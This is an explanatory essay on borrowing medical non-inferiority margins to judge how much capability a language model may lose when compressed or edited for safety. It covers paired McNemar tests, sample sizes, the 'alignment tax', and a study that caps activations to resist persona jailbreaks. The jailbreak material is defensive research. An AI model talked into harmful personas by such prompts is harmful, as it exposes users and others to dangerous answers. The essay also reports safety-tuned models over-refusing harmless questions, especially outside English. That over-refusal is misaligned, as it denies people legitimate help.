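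This explains why M2 exists but doesn't answer the objection that its size is arbitrary. The FDA admits that preserving half the effect is a common choice for heart drugs partly because preserving more would require impractically large trials. It also treats M2 less strictly than M1. A trial that rules out a loss of more than 52% when the plan said 50% may still be acceptable, whereas one that fails to rule out M1 is like a placebo trial that found no significant effect. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that companies had complained that M2 was "vaguely" defined, and that the final version gave no new definition.

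FDA staff have disagreed among themselves too. Citeline's *Xarelto Tested FDA's Comparative Efficacy Powers, But Conservative View Prevailed* describes the review of rivaroxaban, a later rival to warfarin. The medical reviewers thought a new drug should be as effective as existing ones are when used skilfully. Their division's leaders would have withheld approval only if a drug was clearly inferior.

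In its draft guideline, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) treats a preserved share of the effect mainly as a safeguard when the aim is to show that a new drug beats placebo. If the old drug's effect might have shrunk by a third, requiring the new drug to keep half of it leaves room for error. This statistical reason does not show that patients can do without the other half. Losing half of a very large effect could be a disaster, so a company that wants to claim its drug is nearly as good must explain what the loss would mean for patients. The EMA also says that if a trial of feasible size can't rule out an important loss, the company should admit this instead of inventing a margin it can meet.

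EMA's *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) would replace its 2005 *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin*, which already required both clinical and statistical grounds for every margin. Consultation on the draft ran from November 2025 to May 2026, and EMA still listed it as a draft in August 2026. In the United States, FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, from November 2016, was still in force in March 2026.

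### What is a model's placebo?

The following application to edited models is new and comes from neither the medical guidance nor the literature on model editing. The reference model again stands in for the established drug and the edited model for the new drug, but the counterpart to placebo is less obvious.

Random guessing is the most literal counterpart, since it gives the score of something with no ability. The previous model could also serve, because users would have had it if the developer had never released the reference model. The choice greatly changes the measured effect. Suppose the reference model scores 80% on a multiple-choice test with four options, where guessing earns 25%, and its predecessor scored 74%. The effect is 55 points when measured from guessing and 6 points when measured from the predecessor.

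| Placebo | Gain of the reference model | Share to keep | Loss allowed | Lowest score allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing (25%) | 55 points | 90% | 5.5 points | 74.5% |
| Guessing (25%) | 55 points | 50% | 27.5 points | 52.5% |
| Predecessor (74%) | 6 points | 50% | 3 points | 77% |

Even a rule that keeps 90% of the gain over guessing allows a loss of 5.5 points, which is almost the whole improvement over the predecessor. Keeping half, the usual share for heart drugs, would allow a model far worse than its predecessor. The EMA's warning about drugs with very large effects applies here, because almost any useful model is far better than guessing, and the size of that gap is little help in deciding how much loss users can accept.

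With the predecessor as placebo, M1 is the reference model's gain over it. If an edit loses that much, users would do just as well with the old model on this ability. The FDA made a similar comparison when it assessed Xeloda, a treatment for bowel cancer. The standard treatment was a combination of two drugs, fluorouracil and leucovorin. The agency estimated how much the combination improved on fluorouracil alone, the earlier standard, and used that improvement as the effect to preserve. It considered this conservative because fluorouracil probably did some good by itself.

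The table still treats the gain of 6 points as exact. If the 95% interval is 6 ± 1.5 points, the lower end gives M1 = 4.5, and half of that gives M2 = 2.25. An interval that narrow requires about 3,350 questions if the two models differ on 20% of them. With only 1,000 questions, the interval widens to 6 ± 2.7, and M2 drops to about 1.6. A less precise measurement therefore leads to a stricter margin, which rightly encourages developers to measure the gain carefully.

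An edit like the one in the earlier worked example, with a loss of one point and an upper limit of 3.05 by the FDA's standard, would meet M1 but not M2. The edited model would still be better than its predecessor, but the developer couldn't say that it had kept half of the improvement.

The fixed-margin and synthesis methods can disagree about such edits. Suppose a developer tests an edit on 3,000 new questions and finds a loss of 1.2 points, with 11% of answers flipping between right and wrong. The standard error is about 0.61 points, so the upper limit is 1.2 + 1.96 × 0.61, or about 2.4. That exceeds 2.25, and the edit fails the fixed margin. For the synthesis method, half of the measured gain is 3 points, which leaves 1.8 after subtracting the loss. The standard error of the gain is 1.5/1.96 = 0.77, and half of it is 0.38, so the combined standard error is

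√(0.61² + 0.38²) ≈ 0.72

The result is 1.8/0.72 = 2.5, comfortably above the 1.96 needed to pass. The developer should therefore choose the method before seeing the result.

The EMA regards a trial with three groups, on the new drug, the established drug and a placebo, as scientifically the best design, but giving sick people a placebo is often impossible to justify. Rerunning an old model raises no such objection. A developer can give the same questions to the predecessor, the reference model and the edited model on the same day, under the same marking rule, and measure the reference model's gain over its predecessor directly instead of assuming that an old figure still holds.

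In that case the calculation should not treat the gain and the loss as independent, because chance variation in the reference model's marks on those questions affects both. A simpler approach is to take the edited model's mark on each question and subtract the average of the other two models' marks. If the confidence interval for the mean of these differences lies above zero, the edited model has kept more than half of the gain.

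An evaluator must rely on the constancy assumption again if only the old model's published score is still available. A change in prompts or marking can then create or hide a gain, and an effect as large as that of Singh's change of answer filter would outweigh a 6-point improvement. The questions may also have leaked into the newer model's training data, in which case part of the apparent gain is memorisation and M1 is too large. Even a perfect M1 is no use if the test would not have detected the damage, a problem that medical researchers call a lack of assay sensitivity.

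Using the predecessor has weaknesses. If the predecessor scored 79% and the interval for the gain is 1 ± 1.5 points, the data do not show an improvement. There is then no M1, as with aspirin, and the developer needs another basis for the margin. If the predecessor scored only 50%, half of the gain is about 15 points, and a model that lost that much would be useless for many jobs that people had started giving it. A developer could also make the margin more generous by picking an older and weaker predecessor. The natural choice is the most recent model that users could have kept using, though if earlier edits had reduced that model's ability, the standard would be looser too.

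The chosen share also needs justifying, and the reason used in heart trials is weak for models. Heart researchers often settle for preserving half of the effect because they can't recruit enough patients to show that more is preserved. If 11% of answers flip and the developer accepts a 2.5% risk of wrongly passing a bad edit, about 1,700 questions give an 80% chance of showing that a harmless edit stays within 2.25 points, the margin that preserves half of M1. Showing that the edit preserves 80% of M1, a margin of 0.9 points, takes about 10,600 questions. That many may be hard to find for a narrow skill, but for broad abilities they cost far less than patients. A developer who chooses half should be able to say why users can do without the other half.

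## No detectable loss, or proof that the loss is small

A developer can avoid choosing a margin by accepting every edit unless a sound test finds that it made the model worse. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon published such a test in February 2026 for people who modify models to make them cheaper to run. In August, Singh argued that failing to find a loss doesn't show that there is none. On that view, the developer must declare a margin and prove that the loss is smaller.

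### A test that looks for harm

The Amazon test uses only the items that flipped. Suppose b items went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right. If the two models are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to be beneficial as harmful, like a coin toss. The test calculates how often b + c tosses would produce at least b harmful flips:

p = P(X ≥ b), where X is the number of heads in b + c fair tosses

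If p is below 5%, the developer concludes that the model got worse. In the worked example, 60 of the 110 flips are harmful and p is about 0.2, so the edit passes. McNemar introduced the original two-sided test in 1947. Kübler and colleagues' one-sided version tests only for losses. This halves p when the score has fallen, making small losses easier to detect.

Some answers flip even when nothing about the model has changed, so not every flip is damage. Computers round numbers at every step, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the sums depends on the hardware, the software and the other requests in the same batch. Kübler and colleagues reran Llama-3.1 8B in four ways that should have made no difference, such as repeating the same command or using an older type of chip, and between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers flipped. With different software, the score on one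 of the six benchmarks fell by 0.9 points. A rule that rejected any drop of half a point or more on any benchmark would have rejected this unchanged model. The McNemar test found no degradation in any of the four runs.

The test can also detect very small losses if it has enough items. Its chance of detecting a true loss L is roughly

Φ(L · √(n / f) − 1.645)

where n is the number of items, f the flip rate and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. In one experiment, the team ran Llama-3.3 70B with 8-bit numbers in its attention calculations, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. Across 20,282 items, 453 answers went from right to wrong and 395 from wrong to right, a loss of 0.29 points with p = 0.025. At that flip rate (4.2%), a test of this size has about a 67% chance of detecting a loss of 0.3 points. With 1,000 items the chance would be about 12%.

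Questions that never flip use compute without helping to detect a loss. When the team ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times with a little randomness on MMLU-Pro, 5,604 of the 12,032 questions came out the same way every time. Leaving these out would shorten the benchmark by almost half and still keep 86–89% of the flips that two real modifications caused. Developers would have to adjust their margins, though, because a one-point loss on the full benchmark becomes a loss of almost two points on the shortened one.

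### Several benchmarks, one decision

Kübler and colleagues combine results from different benchmarks in three ways:

- **Pooled test.** Add up all the flips and treat them as one large benchmark. This works best when a small loss affects every task.
- **Max drop test.** Find the benchmark where harmful flips most exceed what chance would predict, then simulate coin tosses to see how often chance alone would produce such an excess somewhere. This works best when the damage is confined to one task.
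- **Fisher's method.** Calculate p for each benchmark and add up −2 ln p. A large total means that several benchmarks point towards a loss, even if none is conclusive alone.

They report a degradation if any of the three gives a p-value below 5%. A harmless change could then fail up to 15% of the time, although the rate in their simulations was usually lower.

Llama-3.1 8B with its weights stored in 8 bits lost only 0.11 points overall, and the pooled test did not detect a loss (p = 0.21). But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 17 answers went from right to wrong and 4 went from wrong to right. The max drop test gave p = 0.014, so the model fails under the three-test rule. The GPQA loss could be real damage that doesn't show in the average, or it could be a false alarm, since the rule rejects a change if any one of the three tests detects a loss.

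### What a pass leaves open

With a small test, this approach can miss a real loss. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares methods for answering questions about long videos. In one comparison of 200 items, 35 answers flipped, and the smallest difference the test could detect 80% of the time was 8.3 points. If an edited model flipped answers at that rate and truly lost five points, the one-sided McNemar test would miss the loss about half the time.

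A developer who only looks for harm therefore still has a margin, but it depends on the size of the test, and nobody has asked whether users could accept a loss that large. Kübler and colleagues acknowledge that a model that barely passes may still have lost some accuracy, and that a model that fails may still be useful.

Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) note in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* that most open models choose words partly at random by default, so an unmodified model's scores vary by about 1% from run to run. They call a compressed model "task-lossless" if its accuracy stays within that variation. This standard is reasonable for a single answer, since a user could hardly notice the difference. Over many answers, however, a real loss remains after the random variation averages out. Scores also vary more on short benchmarks, so the standard allows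 larger losses where there is less evidence.

Helcig and colleagues also propose a much stricter standard, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token. If these are p and q, their overlap is

Σ min(p, q)

added up over the tokens. An average overlap of 0.99 means that the models could choose the same token up to 99% of the time. Reaching it took 5 to 6 bits per weight, while some models met the accuracy standard with as few as 3.3. Even so, an answer of 500 tokens would almost always differ somewhere. The measure shows how much a model has changed, but most of those changes may be harmless, and an edit is supposed to change some outputs. A developer could use it on text that has nothing to do with the edit.

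### How many items a margin requires

Proving that a loss is smaller than a margin takes a certain number of items, which Singh calculates from the flip rate. If the edit does no harm on average, the standard error of the measured loss is √(f/n). As in the worked example, the edit passes if the measured loss plus 1.645 standard errors is below the margin M. The measured loss will sometimes be above zero by chance, and 80% of the time it will be no more than 0.84 standard errors above. The margin must therefore leave room for both:

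M = (1.645 + 0.84) · √(f / n)

Solving for n gives

n = 6.18 · f / M²

In Singh's data, the median flip rate on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, is 14.0%. A margin of 2 points therefore requires about 2,164 items (6.18 × 0.14 / 0.02²).

| Benchmark | Median flip rate | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14.0% | 962 | 2,164 | 8,656 |
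| GPQA | 4.8% | 333 | 749 | 2,993 |
| All benchmarks together | 12.0% | 825 | 1,855 | 7,420 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many items because M is squared. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs only about a third as many items, because compression flips fewer of its answers. Treating the scores before and after compression as separate samples would require 7,727 MMLU items for a 2-point margin, more than three times what the paired test needs. GPQA can't support a 1-point margin at this flip rate, because the version Kübler and colleagues used has only 1,192 questions.

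A developer can't make up for a shortage of test questions by asking the same ones several times. Kübler and colleagues warn that counting repeated runs as new items can make the p-value arbitrarily small without adding evidence. The right approach is to average each question's marks across runs, then compare the averages.

These counts assume that the true loss is zero. If the true loss is one point, it is only one point below a 2-point margin, and the MMLU requirement rises from 2,164 questions to 8,656. With zero true loss, using the FDA's 2.5% risk instead of 5% raises the requirement from 2,164 to about 2,750.

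Singh presents the counts as requirements for an equivalence test, but they are too low for that. Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, explains that when the true difference is zero, the calculation must allow for failing through either an apparent loss or an apparent gain. With 2,164 items, a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing the one-sided non-inferiority test but only about a 60% chance of passing the equivalence test. Raising the equivalence test's chance to 80% takes about 3,000 items. The one-sided test is right for most edits, so Singh's counts apply to them.

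The same formula gives the number of items the one-sided McNemar test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of M, so both approaches need the same amount of data to work well.

### Two tests, four outcomes

The table shows the results of both tests for three models from the Amazon experiments and for a hypothetical edit tested on 200 items. The hypothetical edit changes 21 answers from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. The upper bound is the one-sided 95% bound on the loss, in percentage points.

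| Change | Items | Measured loss | Upper bound | Test for harm | Margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, FP8 version | 25,282 | −0.04 | 0.3 | Pass | Pass |
| Llama-3.3 70B, 8-bit attention | 20,282 | 0.29 | 0.5 | Fail | Pass |
| Invented edit | 200 | 3.5 | 8.3 | Pass | Fail |
| Llama-3.1 8B, 4-bit weights | 25,282 | 1.73 | 2.1 | Fail | Fail |

The 70B model has almost certainly lost less than a point, which many developers would accept in exchange for a useful edit. The invented edit may have lost eight points, but its loss is not statistically significant on the McNemar test (p is about 0.16). A developer who relied only on that test would reject the 70B edit and accept the invented one, even though the invented edit's loss may be serious.

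The test for harm is still the better choice when a change shouldn't affect the model at all, because even a tiny loss can reveal a mistake and there is no benefit to weigh against it. Kübler and colleagues found that a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3 70B scored 18% where the original scored 57%. A spot check with other software showed a much smaller drop, which pointed to a bug in the program running the model.

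### The public record on compressed models

Most of the 1,707 comparisons behind Singh's flip rates came from a public leaderboard and used community-made compressed versions of 2023 models. The rest used one vendor's newer compressed versions of Llama 3.1.

| | Community versions | Vendor versions |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median flip rate | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median change in score, up or down | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
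| Equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Significantly different | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

In both groups, the median flip rate was about five times the median change in score. The last three rows add up to slightly more than 100% because a few comparisons showed a significant difference that was still within 2 points. The vendor's versions changed far fewer answers, but a larger share of their comparisons ended up in the "neither" row because fewer losses were big enough to detect and most of the tests were still too small to prove equivalence.

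Small tests explain much of the uncertainty. Of the 1,707 comparisons, 1,311 use MMLU, and the survey counts each of its subjects separately. The whole exam has 14,042 questions, so the average subject has about 246, roughly a ninth of the number needed for a 2-point margin. The 69% and 78% therefore reflect how imprecise most of these individual results are, and are weak evidence of how often compression does harm. The factor of five also depends on test size, because if a change does no harm on average, the measured change in score shrinks towards zero as the test grows, while the flip rate stays the same.

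Singh also compared two popular compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which both use a sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Singh compressed four models five times with each method, using a new sample each time, and tested them on MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems. In five of the eight combinations of model and test, the better method changed with the sample. The average over five samples was more stable.

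Many edits have a similar source of randomness. A steering direction, for example, depends on the texts used to compute it. Testing on more questions gives a more precise result for one edited model, but it doesn't show how the same method would perform with different texts. A developer who repeats the edit has to test the new model too.

### Sixteen claims without a margin

Singh then checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, or nearly as good. The claims came from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation. None had a margin declared in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a figure taken from the results. None came with item-by-item results for the tasks behind it, so outsiders couldn't run a paired test.

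Ten of the sixteen claims had enough items for a margin of 2 points. Five couldn't be assessed because they left out necessary information or used a measure that the audit's method couldn't handle. The remaining claim, from the paper that introduced GPTQ, used 1,838 items against an estimated requirement of 2,010, though a slightly lower flip rate would have made 1,838 enough. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false. The audit makes a good case for better reporting, but it gives no reason to think that these models had lost much capability.

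From this Singh derives a five-line reporting standard:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run the paired test at that margin.
3. Report the flip rate beside the change in score.
4. State how many items the test used and how many it needed.
5. Release the result for every item.

Releasing the results may be the most useful of these. The file is only a few megabytes, and anyone who disagrees with the developer's margin can apply their own.

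The flip rate belongs in the report because both tests measure only the difference between gains and losses. *Instability Floors* (2026), which studies how to audit medical AI agents for bias, simulated an effect that helped in some cases and hurt equally in others, and the McNemar test almost never detected it. The flip rate would reveal such a change but not whether it did more harm than good, so readers need both the flip rate and the difference between gains and losses.

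The standard doesn't set the size of the margin. Singh's 2 points is a round number fixed in advance, like the conventional limits other researchers use. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* also uses 2 points, because that is about the smallest difference its 2,000 items could resolve. This doesn't show that users can accept such a loss, and if 2 points is too much, the test should be larger. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends tying the margin to something of substance, such as a service agreement, an energy budget or a known level of noise.

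Researchers can also report the smallest margin that their data would support and leave the judgement to readers. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this in a study of whether language models can report on their own internal computation. With more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect would have been statistically significant, so a test for any difference would have been of little use to readers. In the worked example, the smallest supported margin is the upper bound of 2.7 points. The developer still needs a margin to decide whether to release the model.

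### From compression to edits

All the flip rates in these tables come from compressed models, and Singh warns against applying them to methods outside the survey. Compression is meant to preserve the original model's output everywhere, while an edit is meant to change some of it. An edit that replaces a single fact might flip almost no other answers, but removing components or steering every token could flip far more than 14% of answers.

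A model that Kübler and colleagues tested gives a rough idea of what heavier changes can do. It was a version of Llama-3.1 8B that had some weights removed and was then trained to recover what it had lost, yet it still flipped 21% of answers and lost 2.6 points. At that flip rate, it would take about 3,250 test items to show that a harmless edit's loss is within 2 points.

The safest course is to measure the edit's own flip rate in a small pilot. If 54 of 300 items flip, the rate is 18%, which requires about 2,800 items at a 2-point margin. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 22%, so about 3,450 items would be more cautious. The developer can count the flips without checking their direction, and so avoid learning from the pilot whether the edit is likely to pass.

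## A loss weighed against what the edit gains

Neither kind of test shows how large a loss is acceptable. On one view, that depends on what the edit is for. A two-point drop in a mathematics score may be acceptable if the edit stops a model from explaining how to poison people, but not if it only makes the model slightly less wordy. A developer who takes this view sets a new margin for each edit.

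Doctors also weigh a loss against a gain when they consider a slightly weaker drug with fewer side effects. Olliaro and Vaillant (2019), in *Designing noninferiority tuberculosis treatment trials*, describe non-inferiority trials as trade-offs. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* recommends that the margin reflect the size of the treatment's other benefits, and that patients, clinicians and researchers ideally set it together. They then have to decide how much effectiveness they would give up for those benefits.

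### What patients would give up

One way to find out is to ask. Rothery, Bojke and colleagues (2016), in *A discrete choice experiment to explore patients' willingness to risk disease relapse*, asked people with psoriatic arthritis to choose between pairs of imaginary treatments that differed in nausea, general health and the risk of relapse. The choices give each improvement a weight. Cutting the risk of relapse from 50% to 30% had a weight of 0.4906, or 0.02453 per percentage point, and going from some nausea to none had a weight of 0.7996. The acceptable extra risk of relapse is therefore

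0.7996 / 0.02453 ≈ 32.6 percentage points

The survey was meant to inform the margin for a future trial, but 32.6 points is a very large margin and there are reasons to distrust it. The analysis left out the 45% of the 247 respondents who failed at least one of three checks by choosing a treatment that was worse in every respect. The same method gives 76.1 points for relief from severe nausea, although the survey never offered a difference in risk of more than 40 points. In focus groups held before the survey, most patients said they didn't want to stop their medication, because they feared a relapse.

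Of the 401 American adults in *Perspectives of US Adults on Antimicrobial Trials With Noninferiority Designs* (Morlock, Rose and Powers, 2023), 51% would refuse to join a trial that allowed a new drug to be 10% less effective than existing ones. By contrast, nearly half of the clinicians in *Noninferiority Margin Size and Acceptance of Trial Results* would accept a shorter course of antibiotics even with a 20% margin on deaths. The questions were too different for a direct comparison, but the people who bear a loss may well weigh it more heavily than the people who prescribe the treatment.

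Lansdorp-Vogelaar, Jagsi and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence-based sizing of non-inferiority trials using decision models*, calculate the margin instead. Their example is a trial that tests whether people who have had small, low-risk growths removed from the bowel can have one follow-up colonoscopy, after ten years, instead of two, after five and ten years. The investigators expected a 1% risk of bowel cancer over ten years with the usual schedule and decided they could tolerate 1.5% with the lighter one.

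The calculation measures outcomes in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. It assumes that a colonoscopy takes away the equivalent of 3.1 healthy days, mostly through worry beforehand. If the cancer risk stayed the same, the lighter schedule would save 8.3 quality-adjusted years per 1,000 patients. Extra cancers offset that gain when the risk reaches 1.42%, so the break-even margin is 0.42 percentage points, slightly stricter than the trial's 0.5. Assuming colonoscopies are 20% less or more burdensome changes the margin only to 0.40 or 0.45. Counting the money saved, at €20,000 per quality-adjusted year, raises it to 0.62. In this example, the decision to count savings affects the margin more than the exact burden of a colonoscopy does.

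### The alignment tax

AI researchers have no common unit like the quality-adjusted life year. They call what is lost in making a model safer the "alignment tax" or "safety tax", though definitions vary. The terms mostly refer to losses from safety training, which changes a model more broadly than a targeted edit does.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts the model's score on general benchmarks after safety training from its score before, the same calculation as for an edit's capability loss. *SAVeR²* (2026) counts only losses of reasoning ability and sets the tax to zero if the score stays level or rises. Chance alone will lower some scores, so under this rule a harmless change tested many times with the worked example's standard error of 1.05 points would show an average tax of about 0.4 points. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts how hard a method is to implement,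 since developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that are easy to add to their existing training.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the loss as something safety training will "inevitably" cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that the studies behind this idea measure different things, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. This seems the better approach, especially since some edits raise benchmark scores.

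To judge whether a three-point capability loss is too large, a developer also has to measure what the edit gained.

### Choosing a point on a trade-off curve

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured both. A chatbot normally plays a helpful assistant, but users can talk it into other roles, some of which give harmful answers. The team recorded a model's activations while it answered as itself and while it played a wide range of characters, such as a ghost or a consultant. The difference between the two averages is a direction, v, which they call the Assistant Axis. Their edit, activation capping, stops the activation h from moving too far from the assistant's end:

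h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along the axis, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If ⟨h, v⟩ is below τ, the edit adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. Otherwise, the edit changes nothing.

The team tried different values of τ and different ranges of layers on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each setting, they plotted the fall in harmful answers to 1,100 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) against the sum of the percentage losses on four benchmarks. Some settings can be ruled out because another prevents more harm with less capability loss. The rest form a trade-off curve, along which more safety means more loss, so choosing a setting on it requires an exchange rate between the two.

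Lu and colleagues largely avoided that choice because they found settings that cut harmful answers by nearly 60% with no apparent loss of capability. The best settings capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and sixteen of Llama's 80. If the loss really is zero, the edit would be worth making at almost any exchange rate between lost capability and fewer harmful answers.

The reduction in harmful answers is far too large to be due to chance, but the evidence on capability is weaker. Three of the benchmarks mark answers right or wrong, so the usual sample-size formula gives the smallest margin each could support with an 80% chance of passing an edit that doesn't reduce capability. The flip rates below come from Singh's compressed models because Lu and colleagues report none for capping.

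| Benchmark | Items | Median flip rate | Smallest margin | With upper-quartile flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,000 | 7.7% | 2.2 points | 3.5 points |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 541 | 5.2% | 2.4 points | 2.9 points |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 1,400 | 5.3% | 1.5 points | 1.6 points |

If capping flips more answers than compression does, all these margins would be larger. The fourth benchmark, EQ-Bench, has only 171 problems on emotional intelligence and grades answers on a scale, so the formula doesn't apply. "No loss" therefore means something like "probably no loss above two or three points". Lu and colleagues call their set of benchmarks limited. They also found scores were consistently 2–3% lower when they ran the models with different software, a change about as large as the losses in question.

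Picking the best of many settings also creates a problem, because a setting can look harmless by luck. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how often this happens. In each of 56 cases (four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions), Raj chose the most effective steering strength for which the confidence intervals on three benchmarks ruled out a loss beyond a set limit. Raj then tested the chosen strengths on new questions.

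| Largest loss allowed | Cases where some steering qualified | Cases that held up on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Raising the limit on capability loss from one point to three added 31 usable edits, but raising it to five added only three more. That small second gain gives a developer a reason to stop at three points without deciding how much capability the edits' benefits are worth. However, part of the first gain comes from the size of the tests. With 1,500 items and a flip rate of 5%, even an edit with no measured loss has an upper confidence bound of about 1.1 points, so it fails the one-point limit.

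The curve also leaves out any capability the benchmarks don't cover. Under the three-point limit, scores on GSM8K, which wasn't used to choose the strength, fell by about ten points on average. That test had only 64 questions, and the drop was clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, but a loss of this size would mean that many of these edits reduce capability more than the curve shows.

### Paying in compute

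Developers can also express the loss as wasted training. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to produce a model with little knowledge of biology, which stood in for dangerous knowledge. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small share of the weights in each layer for biology during training. Articles labelled as biology can change only those weights, which the developer sets to zero after training. The team tested this on a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia.

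To price the side effects, they trained four ordinary models of different sizes and fitted a curve that relates the prediction error, E, to the training compute, C:

E = αC^(−β)

They use this curve to find C′, the compute at which ordinary training would have reached the edited model's error. The compute penalty is 1 − C′/C. A small rise in error can mean a much larger compute penalty. If β were 0.1, a 0.5% rise in error would mean a penalty of about 5%.

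| Method | General knowledge | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 5% | 38% | 99% |
| Leaving out biology articles | −10% | 7% | 95% |
| Leaving out the neighbouring subjects too | −15% | 67% | 96% |

The biology column shows the intended effect. Shilov and colleagues also report a 6% penalty on general knowledge. The negative figures arise because the training time freed by filtering went to other subjects.

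A developer can convert the penalty into money to compare it more easily with other costs of safety. On a $10 million training run, a 5% penalty is $500,000. At higher values, the percentage can understate the compute needed to make up the loss. A 38% penalty means that ordinary training would have reached the same result with 38% less compute, but if the edited model improved along the same curve, making up the loss would take about 61% more (1/0.62 ≈ 1.61).

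This measure suits the developer better than the users. It reflects how much it would take to replace a lost ability, but someone who relies on the model for medical questions doesn't get the ability back just because it would be easy to replace. The result also comes from models far smaller than commercial ones, and it can't be applied directly to a finished model unless the developer has fitted such a curve for that model.

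### A penalty in the score

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, write the price into a formula. Their benchmark gives AI agents 42 tasks that involve reading, repairing or constructing the weights of other networks. The score for a repair starts with the gain, G, which is the improvement as a share of the improvement possible. It then shrinks with D, the drop on other abilities:

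score = G · e^(−2.23D)

Two further factors, one for large edits and one for heavy use of test runs, can each reduce the score by up to 10%. With the constant set at 2.23, a 10% drop in other abilities reduces the score by 20%, and each further 10% drop reduces the remaining score by another 20%. The formula counts a gain in other abilities as zero, so accidental improvements can't raise the score.

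Under this scoring, an edit that causes a 10% drop must achieve 25% more than a harmless one to score the same, since 1/0.8 = 1.25. Marasini and colleagues chose the constants to keep an agent from benefiting by sacrificing the rest of the score to improve one part. That is a sensible aim for a contest, but it doesn't show that users would accept the same tradeoff.

A developer also can't use the formula to decide whether to edit at all. An untouched model scores zero because it has no gain, and an edit with any gain scores higher, however much it damages the model. Even with D at its maximum of 1, the edit would keep about 11% of its score. To decide on a release, a developer has to subtract the harm from the benefit, which requires measuring both in the same unit.

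### A break-even margin for an edit

The bowel cancer calculation can supply such a unit for models, though neither the medical papers nor the work on editing makes this transfer. Suppose an edit prevents g harmful answers for every answer the model gives, and one harmful answer counts as much as w spoiled ordinary answers. The edit breaks even at a loss of

M = w · g

If the edit prevents 30 harmful answers per million and each counts as much as 100 spoiled ones, the margin is 100 × 30/1,000,000 = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. The next table shows how strongly the margin depends on w. The last column assumes a flip rate of 12%.

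| One harmful answer counts as much as | Margin | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 spoiled answers | 0.03 points | 8.2 million |
| 100 spoiled answers | 0.3 points | 82,000 |
| 1,000 spoiled answers | 3 points | 820 |

The middle row already requires more questions than ordinary benchmarks contain. A developer with 1,000 questions could justify this edit only by weighting harmful answers much more heavily than in that row.

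The gain is uncertain too. If the developer finds 50 harmful answers in a million before the edit and 20 in another million afterwards, the 95% interval for the number prevented runs from about 14 to 46. A cautious developer would use the lower end, as the FDA does for a drug's effect, and the margin would shrink to 0.14 points. Even that is an upper limit, because a loss that large would cancel out a gain at the lower end of the interval.

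A percentage cut in jailbreak success can't be used directly in the formula, because the margin also depends on how common jailbreak attempts are. In the Assistant Axis experiment, between 65% and 89% of the persona jailbreaks succeeded before steering. If one conversation in 10,000 contained such an attempt and 80% of the attempts worked, a 60% cut would prevent 48 harmful answers per million conversations. With one answer per conversation and w at 100, the margin would be about 0.5 points. If the attempts were a hundred times rarer, the margin would be only about 0.005 points.

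The benchmark loss must also be converted into an estimate of how many ordinary answers the edit spoils. Benchmark questions are often harder than the ones people usually ask, so a one-point drop may mean that the edit spoils more or less than 1% of ordinary answers. In the score, a repaired answer fully offsets a spoiled one, even though the two answers may go to different people.

### Disputing the exchange rate

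The weakest part of this approach is w. "Harmful answer" covers both an insult and instructions that could kill someone, and people who agree on the facts can still choose values of w that differ by a factor of a hundred. A developer can also choose w after seeing the results and justify nearly any loss. Similarly, according to Schumi and Wittes, medical investigators sometimes start from the trial they can afford and justify the margin afterwards. If the developer gains from the edit, through better publicity or less legal risk, and users bear the loss, the developer has a conflict of interest in setting w.

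The loss may also fall on people the benchmarks leave out. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four models with versions whose refusals had been removed. It used harmless questions that sound risky, in English and five other languages, and measured how often a judging model found the version without refusals more helpful. That rate was mostly higher outside English. Refusals explained only part of the loss in helpfulness, since the safer model's answers were often less informative even when both versions answered. In several languages, users lost more helpfulness than in English and also got less protection.

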